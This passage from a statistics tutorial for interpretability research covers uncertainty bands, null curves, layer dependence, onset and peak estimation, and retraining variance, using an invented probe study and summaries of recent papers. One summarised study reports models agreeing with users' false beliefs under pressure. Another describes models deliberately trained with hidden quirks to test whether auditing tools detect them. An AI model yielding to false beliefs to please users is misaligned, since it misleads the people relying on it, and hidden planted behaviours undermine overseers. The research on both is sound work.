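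They also set aside 20% of the data before developing anything, and used it once at the end. This avoids overlap between test sets but gives a less precise estimate. In the invented example, one untouched test set of 200 sentences would give a standard error of 0.025 and an interval of about ±0.05. This interval is wider than the corrected interval over splits, but requires fewer assumptions.

### What to write beside a band

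A caption should first state what the researcher resampled, because the word "seed" alone doesn't make this clear. Eve and colleagues point out that when a method is refit on a fixed split, the error due to which examples are in the test set stays the same. If the method has no randomness, refitting gives the same result every time.

The caption should also name the unit the researcher split by. Mavani and colleagues took up to four stretches of data from each series and kept them on the same side of the split. If the 1,000 invented sentences came from 200 film reviews, the researcher should split by review, not by sentence. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognising a review from its other sentences, and the interval would be too narrow.

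Next, the caption has to give the number of splits and the sizes of the training and test sets, which a reader needs to apply or undo the correction. It then has to state whether the band is a standard deviation or a confidence interval and, for an interval, which formula the researcher used. A standard deviation needs no correction because it has no claimed coverage. With only five splits, a researcher can also print all five scores in an appendix so that readers can compute other statistics.

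The last item is what stayed fixed. In most probing studies, this includes the dataset, the language model's training run and every choice in the analysis.

For the invented study, a caption could read: "Accuracy of linear probes at each layer of model A, averaged over five random splits of 1,000 sentences (800 for training, 200 for testing), with probes refitted on each split. Bands are 95% confidence intervals with the Nadeau–Bengio correction. All splits use the same sentences, the same copy of model A and the same way of averaging activations."

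## When significance tests fit layer-wise curves

A band gives the uncertainty of each point on a curve separately, but most conclusions from a layer-wise figure concern the whole curve. In the invented study, probe accuracy on model A rises to 0.85 at layer 6 and then falls. The researcher could draw any of six conclusions from that curve, and they require different tests.

| Conclusion | Suitable test |
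|---|---|
| Sentiment is readable at some layer | Compare the curve's highest point with the highest point of each null curve |
| Sentiment becomes easier to read with depth | Calculate one slope for each independent unit, such as a film review, and test the slopes |
| Sentiment is easiest to read at layer 6 | Redraw the whole curve on resampled data and report the range of peak layers |
| Sentiment first becomes readable at layer 3 | Require a run of layers above a threshold, and set the length of the run on null curves |
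| Two curves have the same shape | Slide one along the other, or resample in blocks of layers |
| On these 1,000 sentences, the probes scored highest at layer 6 | None |

A null curve is the result of running the same analysis on a null model. A common alternative to tests that use null curves is to run a separate test at every layer and mark the layers that pass. This treats the 12 layers as separate experiments, although they give closely related measurements of one network.

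### Why neighbouring layers move together

Because of the residual stream, the activations at layer 7 are those at layer 6 plus a change that is often small. The probes at the two layers also use the same sentences, labels and splits, so an easy test set raises both scores.

Dependence between layers changes how often a layer-wise curve contains a false positive. Suppose the activations hold no information about sentiment and the researcher tests each of the 12 layers at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. If the layers were identical, all 12 tests would give the same result and the chance would be 5%. Real layers lie between these extremes, so a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests is stricter than necessary.

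Dependence between layers makes runs of significant layers more likely to occur by chance. At a 0.05 threshold, the chance that three given layers all pass by luck is 0.05³ = 0.000125 if they are independent, but up to 0.05 if they are identical. A reader may trust a result more when three neighbouring layers all pass the test, but if those layers are nearly identical, three passes provide little more evidence than one.

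A smooth curve may contain few independent observations. The average of n values whose neighbours have a correlation of φ is roughly as precise as the average of n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent values. Twelve layers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to four independent layers, and eighty layers with a correlation of 0.9 are also equivalent to about four. A deeper network therefore does not necessarily provide more evidence.

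### One test for the whole curve

The researcher can replace the 12 tests with a single test of the curve's highest point:

1. Find the highest accuracy on the real curve, which is 0.85.
2. Make one null model, by shuffling the labels once or by giving the network random weights, and analyse it at all 12 layers.
3. Find the highest accuracy on this null curve, at whichever layer it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for more null models, and compute the Monte Carlo p-value from the highest points.

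Each null curve gets the same 12 chances of a lucky score as the real curve, so the p-value needs no further correction. The researcher has to use the same shuffle at every layer so that neighbouring layers of a null curve stay as dependent as those of the real one. In the invented example, suppose the highest accuracies of the 20 random copies of model A lie between 0.70 and 0.79. The p-value for the whole curve is then 0.048. A Bonferroni correction would require 239 copies.

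Any single layer that scores above 0.79 is also significant, and the chance of even one false positive across the whole curve is about 5%. The method loses power if null scores are much higher at some layers than at others, because the highest null scores then come mostly from those layers. To reduce this problem, the researcher can first subtract each layer's average null score and divide by the standard deviation of that layer's null scores.

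*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a null of this kind to compare 14 models trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers took recordings of six people watching the same three hours of a television series, cut them into short time windows, and measured how far two models agreed on which windows were alike. For each pair of models, they reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 and 24 layers have 288 such pairs, so the best score will be high partly by luck.

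The researchers built the null by shifting one model's sequence of windows relative to the other's, wrapping the end around to the start. This kept each model's activations smooth over time but broke the alignment between them. They applied the same shift to every layer before taking the best score, so the null scores also benefited from that selection. All 78 pairs of EEG models from different families were significant against the null at the 5% level on one similarity measure, and 75 were on another.

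The null also changed the interpretation of a trend. The raw similarity between an EEG model called FEMBA and the image model DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, but the null scores rose at a similar rate, and the excess over the null did not grow consistently. The two kinds of model agreed more than chance predicts, but the apparent convergence with size came mostly from the rise in null scores.

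### A curve that rises with depth

A correlation between layer number and score seems a natural way to test whether a curve rises. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had language models write academic references from memory and checked which parts were wrong. They then trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 64 layers, to detect errors in each part of a reference, such as the title or the DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the DOI, they found a Spearman correlation, which compares only rank orders, of 0.763 between layer number and AUC (p = 3.87 × 10⁻⁷).

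The usual formula gives that p-value for 32 independent observations. All the layers Chen and colleagues mention have even numbers, so they presumably probed every second layer and counted each as an observation. But the 32 scores come from one network and one set of references, and scores from neighbouring layers probably rise and fall together. Smooth curves often drift in one direction by chance. A random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, would often produce a correlation this strong.

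The p-value also doesn't show how small the trend is. Chen and colleagues describe the DOI curve as "fluctuating narrowly around 0.878". The curve for authors climbs from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46, but it has a lower correlation (0.600) and a larger p-value. The correlation depends on ranks, not on the size of each step, so one of the flattest curves has the most significant rise.

The researchers also tested whether the curves for the five parts of a reference differ in shape. They shuffled the scores among the five parts 10,000 times and never got correlations as varied as the real ones, which gives p < 0.0001. But shuffling mixes pieces of the smooth curves together, so the null curves are jagged. Any set of smooth curves that do not all drift the same way can easily have more varied correlations than these. The result therefore adds little to the figure, which shows that the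 curve for the year falls while those for authors and titles recover after an early dip.

A better test would use a unit that the study repeats, such as the research topic. Chen and colleagues asked for references on 50 topics and kept all references on a topic on the same side of the training split, which leaves ten topics for testing. They could calculate the curve's slope separately for each of these ten. If all ten slopes were positive, a two-sided sign test would give p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002. That p-value would not depend on the number of layers, and it would support a claim about topics like these in this one network.

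Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, had such a unit from the start. They used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. For each listener, they predicted the activity of 416 brain regions from the activations at each of the 12 layers of a multilingual version of BERT, which gave a complete layer-wise curve for every region.

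To compare two layers, the researchers calculated each listener's difference in score between them and averaged the differences. If the layers were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so they randomly flipped the signs many times to see how large an average chance would produce. Each listener contributes one number to a comparison, so the test is valid however strongly the layers depend on each other. The researchers also corrected for testing 416 regions.

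Most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most regions. Earlier studies had reported that deeper layers match higher-level brain areas, but Yang and colleagues found no such progression. Because they sampled listeners, their test supports a claim about listeners and gives weaker evidence about other language models. With 28 or 49 people, it could also have missed a small real difference. When they repeated the comparison in English, GPT-2 also showed few differences between layers, while a larger model, Mistral, showed clearer ones in a limited set of regions.

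### The height and place of a peak

A researcher who reports the best layer's score picks it because it is high, and some of its height is luck. Suppose all 12 layers of model A had the same true accuracy of 0.85, and each measured score included independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of the 12 scores would be, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the true value. The reported peak would therefore average about 0.866, which is 0.016 too high, even though that layer is no better than the others.

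Dependence between layers reduces this bias, because noise that all layers share raises or lowers the whole curve and cannot create a peak. If the noise at every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would halve to 0.008.

The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of sentences and score it on another. The researcher could train her probes on 600 sentences, choose the best layer on 200 and report that layer's accuracy on the last 200. If every layer's true accuracy were 0.85, the chosen layer would average 0.866 on the sentences used to choose it and 0.85 on the last 200. She can then rotate the sentences through the three roles so that every sentence counts toward the final score.

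Her five splits are not quite a substitute, because their test sets overlap. If she chose the layer on one split and scored it on another, about a fifth of the bias, or 0.003, would remain. Averaging over the splits first would not remove the bias either, because she would still choose the layer with the highest average and report that average.

A clean score for the chosen layer does not show that it is the right layer, because the peak might move with other data. If the researcher's sentences came from 200 film reviews, she could estimate how far it would move by drawing 200 reviews at random with replacement, recalculating accuracy at all 12 layers and recording the peak. She would have to keep each sentence's 12 results together to preserve the dependence between layers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she does this 1,000 times and the peak falls at layer 5 in 230 cases, at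 layer 6 in 450 and at layer 7 in 280. She could then report that the peak lies in layers 5 to 7, though such a range is only approximate when several layers are nearly tied.

Chen and colleagues report 95% intervals for the peak layer of each part of a reference. The interval for the year contains only layer 2, and the one for authors runs from layer 44 to layer 46. They describe 10,000 resamples with random noise of 0.001 added to break ties, but do not say what they resampled.

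The bootstrap cannot have resampled the layers, because drawing 32 layers at random with replacement would have left layer 2 out of 36% of the resamples, and the peak would have fallen elsewhere. The narrow intervals would make sense if the resamples differed only in the added noise, since layer 2 would then need a lead of only about 0.003 in AUC for the whole interval to fall on it. The choice of test topics probably matters much more than this noise, since the model's accuracy on titles ranged from near zero on some topics to over 90% on others.

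These intervals therefore do not show that the peaks would stay at the same layers on new references. Chen and colleagues write that the intervals of four of the five parts do not overlap, but those for authors and the DOI both include layer 46. Resampling the topics and recomputing all five curves would give intervals with a clear meaning, though ten test topics is a small sample.

Yang and colleagues resampled their listeners 5,000 times and recorded how often each layer came out best for each brain region. The share of resamples won by the top layer is a simple measure of how stable a region's preferred layer is. A map of each region's best layer looks the same whether that share is 95% or 20%, so the share should appear next to the map.

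### The layer where a signal begins

An onset depends on a threshold, and a fixed threshold such as 0.6 may bear little relation to the null. In the invented example, the random copies of model A all scored at least 0.66 at layer 6, so a threshold of 0.6 would produce an onset even in networks that have learned nothing.

Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, studied how to set such a rule using Boltz-1, a network that predicts the shape a protein and a smaller molecule take when they bind. They trained probes at each of its 48 layers to identify the parts of a protein that line the pocket where the molecule sits. They reported an onset partly because the highest of 48 noisy scores tends to be too high. If the layers were equal and their noise independent, it would be too high by about 2.2 standard deviations on average.

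Their rule works as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels within each protein, so that each protein keeps the same number of pocket positions.
2. Refit the probes at all 48 layers with this one shuffle, which gives a null curve.
3. Repeat this 100 times and set each layer's threshold at the 96th of its 100 null scores, in ascending order.
4. Define the onset as the first layer that begins a run of five layers above their thresholds.

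The researchers used simulated data, where they knew the true onset, to choose how many consecutive layers to require. The data had 200 proteins and 65 layers, with a signal that began at layer 20. The noise was either independent at each layer or had a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring layers. When the signal was strong, every rule found the right onset. When the signal was weak and the noise independent, requiring three consecutive layers put the onset at layer 22. With correlated noise, the same rule put it at layer 1, while requiring five layers put it at layer 20.

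They then checked the rule on their real null curves, comparing each one with thresholds from the other 99. Null curves contain no signal, so any onset found on one is a false positive. The last column below shows the false-positive rates that 48 independent layers would give at the same 5% level.

| Layers required in a row | False onsets on the real null curves | False onsets if layers were independent |
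|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% to 71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22% to 32% | 11% |
| 3 | 12% to 17% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5% to 9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4% to 7% | 0.001% |

Dependence between layers makes it somewhat less likely that any layer will be significant by chance, but far more likely that several in a row will be. A researcher who assumed independence would treat three significant layers in a row as very strong evidence, when the true error rate was more than 20 times higher than she assumed. If she shuffled the labels separately at each layer, her null curves would understate how often such runs occur by chance, because separate shuffles remove much of the dependence between neighbouring layers.

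Researchers should choose the run length using null curves from their own study rather than adopt five as a convention. Each rate in the table comes from 100 null curves, so a true rate of 5% could easily appear as 3% or 7%. The right length also depends on how similar a network's layers are to each other. In a 12-layer model, a run of five layers cannot start after layer 8, so the rule would miss any later onset.

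On the real proteins, the onset was uninformative. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues divided the proteins into four groups according to whether the protein's family and the pocket's shape resembled examples available before the network's training cutoff. In every group, the probes beat the threshold at all 48 layers, so the onset was always the first layer. The researchers reported this and used a measure they had announced in advance for such a case, the first layer to reach 90% of the total gain over the first layer. With one set of features, the four groups reached this point at layers 14, 15, 17 and 22. The group with a familiar family and an unfamiliar pocket was the latest with this set and with the two others. The order of the other three groups changed between feature sets, and none of the depths has a confidence interval.

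When a study compares onsets between groups or models, a difference in signal strength can look like a difference in timing, because a weak signal rises above a fixed threshold later than a strong one even if both begin at the same layer. Rana's rule in *The Shape of Wisdom* is less prone to this error because it sets the threshold halfway between chance and each curve's own peak.

An estimated onset can be correct but still uncertain. In the simulation with a weak signal and correlated noise, the five-layer rule found the true onset, but resampling the proteins gave an interval from layer 0 to layer 22. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues recommend treating such an onset as unresolved.

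### Two curves with the same shape

Researchers sometimes explain one layer-wise curve by another that rises and falls at the same depths. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) did this for the 26- and 42-layer versions of the language model Gemma 2. The first curve showed how fast the error of sparse autoencoders falls as they gain features. The second showed the curvature of the activations, meaning how far they bend away from a flat surface. With each layer as an observation, curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the first curve in the smaller model and 93% in the larger. The standard test gave p < 10⁻¹⁰ for both.

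Zaher and colleagues did not rely on those p-values. In the curve they wanted to explain, the correlation between neighbouring layers was 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.99 in the larger. At those values, the rough formula for the number of independent layers gives less than one. The formula is unreliable for series this short and smooth, but its result still shows that 26 or 42 is far too many.

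They therefore used a circular shift, as Waehner and colleagues did with time windows, but along the layers. They slid one curve along the other by one layer, then two, and so on, with the last layers wrapping round to the start. This changes the curves' alignment but keeps their smoothness. In both models, the true alignment fitted better than any shifted one, which gives p = 1/26 = 0.038 and p = 1/41 = 0.024, the smallest p-values the method can give with that many layers. (One layer of the larger model had no usable value in this analysis.)

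The method cannot give a p-value of 0.05 or lower on a single network with fewer than 20 layers. For the 12-layer model A, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/12, or 0.083. Wrapping also places the last layer next to the first, which creates a jump that a real curve would not have. If the two ends of a curve differ a lot, this jump may make the shifted versions fit badly, and the p-value would then be too small.

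Zaher and colleagues also tried to predict layers that they had left out. They left out about a quarter of the layers in one continuous block, because a single missing layer is easy to estimate from its neighbours. They also dropped the layer on each side of the block from the training data. A flexible curve based on depth alone explained 99% of the variation when fitted to every layer, but on the missing blocks it did worse than predicting the overall average. A model based on curvature and intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which nearby activations vary, still explained 83% of the variation there in the smaller network and 96% in the larger.

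The comparison favours geometry partly because flexible curves predict poorly beyond the layers they were fitted to. Geometry could not predict what remained after the researchers removed the smooth trend with depth, and depth could not predict what remained after they removed the part explained by geometry. Their better evidence that geometry itself matters comes from 150 artificial datasets in which they varied curvature and dimension independently.

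A block bootstrap suits claims about the similarity between the layers of two networks. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 language models on 2,048 web texts. For each text, they found the ten others with the closest activations at each layer. They scored each pair of layers by the share of these neighbours the two layers had in common. For each pair of models, this gives a grid with one model's layers as rows and the other's as columns. They claimed that layers at similar relative depths agree more, so scores near the grid's diagonal should be higher than the rest.

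A t-test that treated every cell as independent gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for every pair of models. But the cells are not independent, because all the cells in a row share one layer and neighbouring rows come from similar layers. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each grid into overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells and built 100,000 new grids for each pair from randomly chosen blocks. These grids keep the similarity between neighbouring cells but not the diagonal. The largest p-value rose to 0.00484, or 0.0154 with blocks of 10 × 10 cells.

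Choosing a block size takes judgement. Blocks have to be wide enough to contain most of the dependence between layers, but the smallest model has only 16 layers, so a 10-layer block covers more than half of them. Reassuringly, the results hold at both block sizes.

Wolfram and Schein tested hundreds of pairs but needed no correction for multiple testing, because they claimed that the pattern holds for every pair. The p-value for that claim is the largest of the individual p-values. A claim that at least one pair shows the pattern would need a correction, since one pair among hundreds could easily pass by chance. Likewise, a claim that every layer beats the null needs no correction, but a claim that some layer does needs either a correction or a test of the curve's highest point.

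In both studies, the conclusion survived because the pattern was strong. A more ordinary result, such as p = 0.01 from a test that treats layers or cells as independent, could easily lose significance after either correction.

### When no test is needed

Describing a fixed network's results on a fixed dataset requires no statistical inference. "On these 1,000 sentences, averaged over these five splits, model A's probes scored highest at layer 6" reports a calculation, and a p-value would add nothing to it. The claim that model A represents sentiment best at layer 6 is an inference, because it is no longer limited to those sentences and splits.

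A test is also unnecessary when a difference is far larger than any noise the researcher has measured, as with the jumps in *The Shape of Wisdom*. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a similar case from an intervention. It identifies the attention heads that matter most when a model judges whether a statement is true, and those that matter most when a user pressures the model to accept a false belief. In a small Gemma model, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. Switching off the shared heads raised the rate at which the model agreed with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts moved only from 69% to 70%.

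Agreement changed by 53 points, and with 200 questions in each condition, the standard error of that change would be about 4 points. The accuracy figures are more useful than a p-value because they show that the intervention did not simply break the model. The 1-point gain in accuracy is well within the noise. A claim that the intervention improved the model's judgement would need a significance test, and the gain would almost certainly fail it.

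Pandey did test the overlap between the two lists of heads for significance, and here the raw count can mislead. The model has 208 heads, so two random lists of 15 would share about one. But if the important heads for both tasks tend to be in the same layers, the lists will overlap more than that even if the heads have nothing else in common. Pandey therefore shuffled heads only within their layers, so that the random lists had the same distribution across layers as the real ones. The overlap was still significant (p < 10⁻⁴) in all eight models tested this way.

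A gap can be called "far larger than the noise" only relative to noise that someone has measured. In the invented example, a 30-point gap between layers 1 and 6 would need no test for sentences like the researcher's in model A, but she has not measured how much the gap would change if someone trained the model again.

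## When a numerical difference between models means something

Suppose the researcher in the invented example also has model B, which has 12 layers like model A but more activation values per layer. She fits probes at layer 6 of model B on the same five splits, and they score 0.86, 0.88, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.86. The mean is 0.87, compared with 0.85 for model A.

Before a researcher writes that sentiment is easier to read from model B than from model A, she needs to know whether the 0.02 gap is larger than the noise in her measurements, whether it would survive retraining both models, and whether it is large enough to matter. A significance test over data splits addresses only the measurement noise.

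### Two models on the same splits

| | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 | Split 5 | Mean and corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.850 ± 0.029 |
| Model B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.870 ± 0.019 |
| B minus A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.020 ± 0.013 |

With the correction for overlapping splits, the two models' individual intervals overlap from 0.851 to 0.879, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.007 to 0.033. Because this interval excludes zero, the data distinguish the models despite the overlap.

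The difference is more precise than either score because the two scores rise and fall together across splits. Split 4 was easy for both models and split 5 was hard for both, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here gives 0.00025 + 0.00010 − 0.00030 = 0.00005. If she had drawn separate random splits for each model, the covariance would have been about zero, the standard deviation of the difference would have been about 0.019 instead of 0.007, and the interval would have included zero.

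Pairing results reduces noise only when the two models share the source of variation. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, the probe on the base version of a small Qwen model beat the probe on the instruction-tuned version by 0.105 and 0.126 with two of the probe seeds, and tied with it on the third. Using the same seed does not make probes in two different networks start out meaningfully alike, so subtracting seed by seed removes little noise. The average over seeds is more useful here.

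Two intervals in one figure may also measure different sources of uncertainty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares probes with language models that do the same job. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random seeds and kept the best one on validation data, so the probes' intervals show how much the result depends on which seed was selected. They ran each language model once, without randomness, so its interval shows the noise from a finite test set. They say these are the main sources of uncertainty in each case, which is reasonable for reading one bar at a time. But a finite test set affects the probes as well, so it would be better to estimate the gap between a probe and a language model by resampling the test examples for both together.

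Some measurement noise comes from hardware settings. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained hundreds of probes on activations computed at different numerical precisions. Accuracy differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between precisions. That is small next to the researcher's 2-point gap, but it is a reason not to interpret a gap of 0.3 points.

### Training the models again

The interval 0.020 ± 0.013 describes two particular trained networks. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a trained network, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it, including the architecture, the training data and the rest of the training setup. The claim that model B's design makes sentiment easier to read is about procedures, so the unit of replication is the training run, and the researcher has only one run of each model.

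Suppose, again with invented numbers, that retraining alone moves a layer-6 score by a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap between two runs of the same model then has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 = 0.028. About half of such pairs would differ by 0.02 or more, so the gap between models A and B would be unremarkable. If the true difference between the two procedures were 0.02, she would need about 17 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. More splits or sentences would not help, because they only measure the same two networks more precisely.

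Sellam and colleagues produced the best-known evidence on how large this variation is. They trained the language model BERT 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training examples. From each copy they built systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. These systems had fairly steady accuracy, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points. Sellam and colleagues also measured gender bias, as the correlation between how a system treated 60 occupations and the actual gender balance of those occupations. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across copies, so other properties of a model can vary widely between training runs even when accuracy is fairly steady.

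To include both kinds of uncertainty, they resampled the training runs and the test examples at the same time, a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. They used it to compare two ways of reducing the bias with extra text in which they had swapped the gendered pronouns. Continuing to train the existing 25 copies on this text gave a bias correlation of 0.256, and training 25 new copies on it from scratch gave 0.192.

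| What the researchers resampled | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|
| Training runs and occupations | 0.132 |
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |

A study that repeated the training but treated the 60 occupations as the full population would have reported a clear result. Most interpretability studies instead ignore variation between training runs, because they resample the data but use only one trained copy of each model.

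Pairing works for training runs too. When Sellam and colleagues compared each original copy with its own continued version, the average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), although the ranges for the two groups overlapped. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used a similar design to test whether it helps to train a model on artificial symbol sequences before real text. The average score on later tasks rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three paired runs, while the baseline varied by only 0.5. The change in a grammar score ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown a gain or a loss. Researchers cannot pair training runs when they compare models from different developers.

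### What moves when a model is retrained

Recent results suggest that how much a model varies between training runs depends heavily on what the researcher measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration of a Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points, which overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. But the share of the model's reasoning in Greek was 1.00 every time, and the reasoning's length stayed between 132 and 152 words.

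Retraining noise also depends on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' did not. An estimate of retraining noise from a small model may therefore be too large for a big one. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, so a researcher with only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of studying an unusual one. Larger models still generally outperformed smaller ones across the runs.

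A component's location in a network seems to vary more between training runs than the overall pattern of layers does. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that look back at the previous word fragment, using nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but their position in the network varied considerably between runs and even more between sizes. *Logic Before Language* (2026) measured how similar each layer's activations were to every other layer's and found very similar patterns in three runs of the same model. A claim that two models differ in the exact layer of some component therefore needs repeated training runs more than a claim about the broad arrangement of layers does.

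Summaries that depend on a threshold can exaggerate small differences between runs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from each other only in their seed. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate at completing sentences such as "John gave an apple to" with the right name. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer. They tested each set by replacing its activations with those from another sentence and counting how often the model gave the other sentence's answer. With the required success rate set at 0.95, some of the five models needed two heads and others three.

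A difference in the number of heads two models need may reflect a difference in mechanism, but it can also result from a small difference in success rates near the threshold. With a 95% threshold, if the best pair of heads succeeds 94.9% of the time in one model and 95.1% in another, the first needs a third head and the second does not. In one of the models, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed steady. A reader comparing such counts should ask for the success rates behind them. The same applies to onset layers.

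### Differences in how developers trained the models

Changing only the seed keeps the training recipe fixed, but real models also differ in their recipes. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested how much the recipe affects interpretability scores. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have some odd behaviour, to check whether interpretability tools detect it. The team trained 61 of them from two small language models. Each had one of three harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes.

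They used seven training methods and adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of a reference model. They then applied four interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The scores still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods often changed from one quirk to another and sometimes from one base model to the other.

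The largest gap came from distillation, where a new model learns the quirk only from text written by an already trained model. On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models distilled from a directly trained model, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. The distilled models had a lower average for every quirk and both base models.

Reshuffling the training data changed the scores little, which the researchers take as evidence that the differences between methods are not random noise. They tested three orderings, and only on the cake quirk, which the tools generally detected poorly, so the scores had little room to vary. They also reshuffled only the data for the extra training that created the quirk, and the underlying language model stayed the same.

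These scores are for detecting a planted behaviour, and probe accuracy at a layer may be less sensitive to the training recipe. Still, models A and B probably differ in training data, objective and later fine-tuning. Even if the 0.02 gap persisted across 17 retrainings of each model, it would be a difference between two complete recipes, so the researcher could not attribute it to activation width.

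### The smallest difference of interest

With enough data, a significance test will detect a difference of any size. To decide whether a difference matters, the researcher has to say beforehand how small a gap she would ignore. Statisticians call this limit the smallest difference of interest, and it makes it possible to test whether two models are practically the same:

1. Choose a margin, Δ, before looking at the results.
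2. Test whether the true difference is greater than −Δ, and separately whether it is less than Δ, each at the 5% level.
3. Call the models equivalent if both tests succeed.

Two models count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies between −Δ and Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference that matters. For models A and B, the 90% interval runs from 0.010 to 0.030. If the margin Δ is 0.04, the models are equivalent even though the difference is significant. If the margin is 0.02, the interval includes values on both sides of the margin, so we can't tell from the data whether the difference matters.

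A non-significant difference does not show that two models perform the same. Suppose the paired difference had been 0.010 ± 0.030. The interval includes zero, so a test would find no significant difference, and many papers would write that the models perform the same. But the interval also includes 0.04, twice the gap that was significant above, so the study would be too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Papers often call models "comparable" on no more evidence than this.

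Equivalence tests are rare in interpretability, but Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran them in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They wanted to show that their new kind of sparse autoencoder, which also models relations between features, reconstructs a model's activations about as well as two standard designs. They used 100 samples for each method and a margin of 0.001, and report that every 90% confidence interval lay inside the margin.

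They give no reason for choosing a margin of 0.001, which is about a tenth of the reconstruction loss in their main comparison (0.0108 for the new method, 0.0110 and 0.0097 for the standard ones). Whether a difference of that size matters depends on how the features will be used. These losses are also hard to reconcile with the tests. The two standard designs differ by 0.0013 and the new method is 0.0011 worse than the better of them, so an interval centred on either gap could not fit inside ±0.001. The tests presumably used different samples from the main comparison.

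The choice of margin should depend on the claim. For a probe that will monitor a deployed model, the margin could be the number of extra missed cases the operator would tolerate. For a claim about model designs, a gap much smaller than the variation from retraining is of little use for choosing between them, unless it has been estimated precisely from many runs. In the invented example, that variation is 0.028 between single runs, so a margin of 0.001 would make no sense.

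### Test items that belong together

Test items often come in groups, and a comparison between models can go wrong if the analysis ignores this. One example uses behavioural scores, which measure whether a model's final answer is right, rather than activations. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark of 2025 contains 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems, with different names and numbers from the originals. Most of the 25 language models in the study did worse on these versions, and the study concluded that such models lack genuine reasoning ability.

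Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the comparison on 20 of the models. They analysed it with a mixed-effects model, which separates the effect under study from differences between groups of items. For each language model, they fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × (new version) + u

Here a is the typical difficulty, b is the change from an original problem to a new version, and u is the extra ease or difficulty of one problem and all its versions. The analysis treats the 100 values of u as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread from the data. Because an original and its versions share u, b measures only the change within problems.

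Without u, the analysis would treat the 5,000 new versions as independent questions. If a model's answers to versions of the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 answers would carry about as much information about its overall accuracy as 196 independent ones. To account for this correlation in their intervals, Długosz and colleagues resampled whole problems 2,000 times and refitted the statistical model each time.

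The change was significant for only eight of the 20 language models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had reported no significant increase in their range. When the researchers added number size to the statistical model as a second effect, the change was no longer significant for four of those eight.

This weakens the original conclusion but does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original problems, a model that solves 80% of them has a standard error of about 4 points on that score alone, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily go undetected. Testing each model separately also ignores how many of the scores changed in the same direction. A joint analysis of all 20 could detect a small shared decline, though models with shared ancestry would not count as independent cases. None of the 20 is recent,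 and all have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

The researcher with models A and B could use the same approach:

log-odds that the probe is right = a + b × (model B) + u + v

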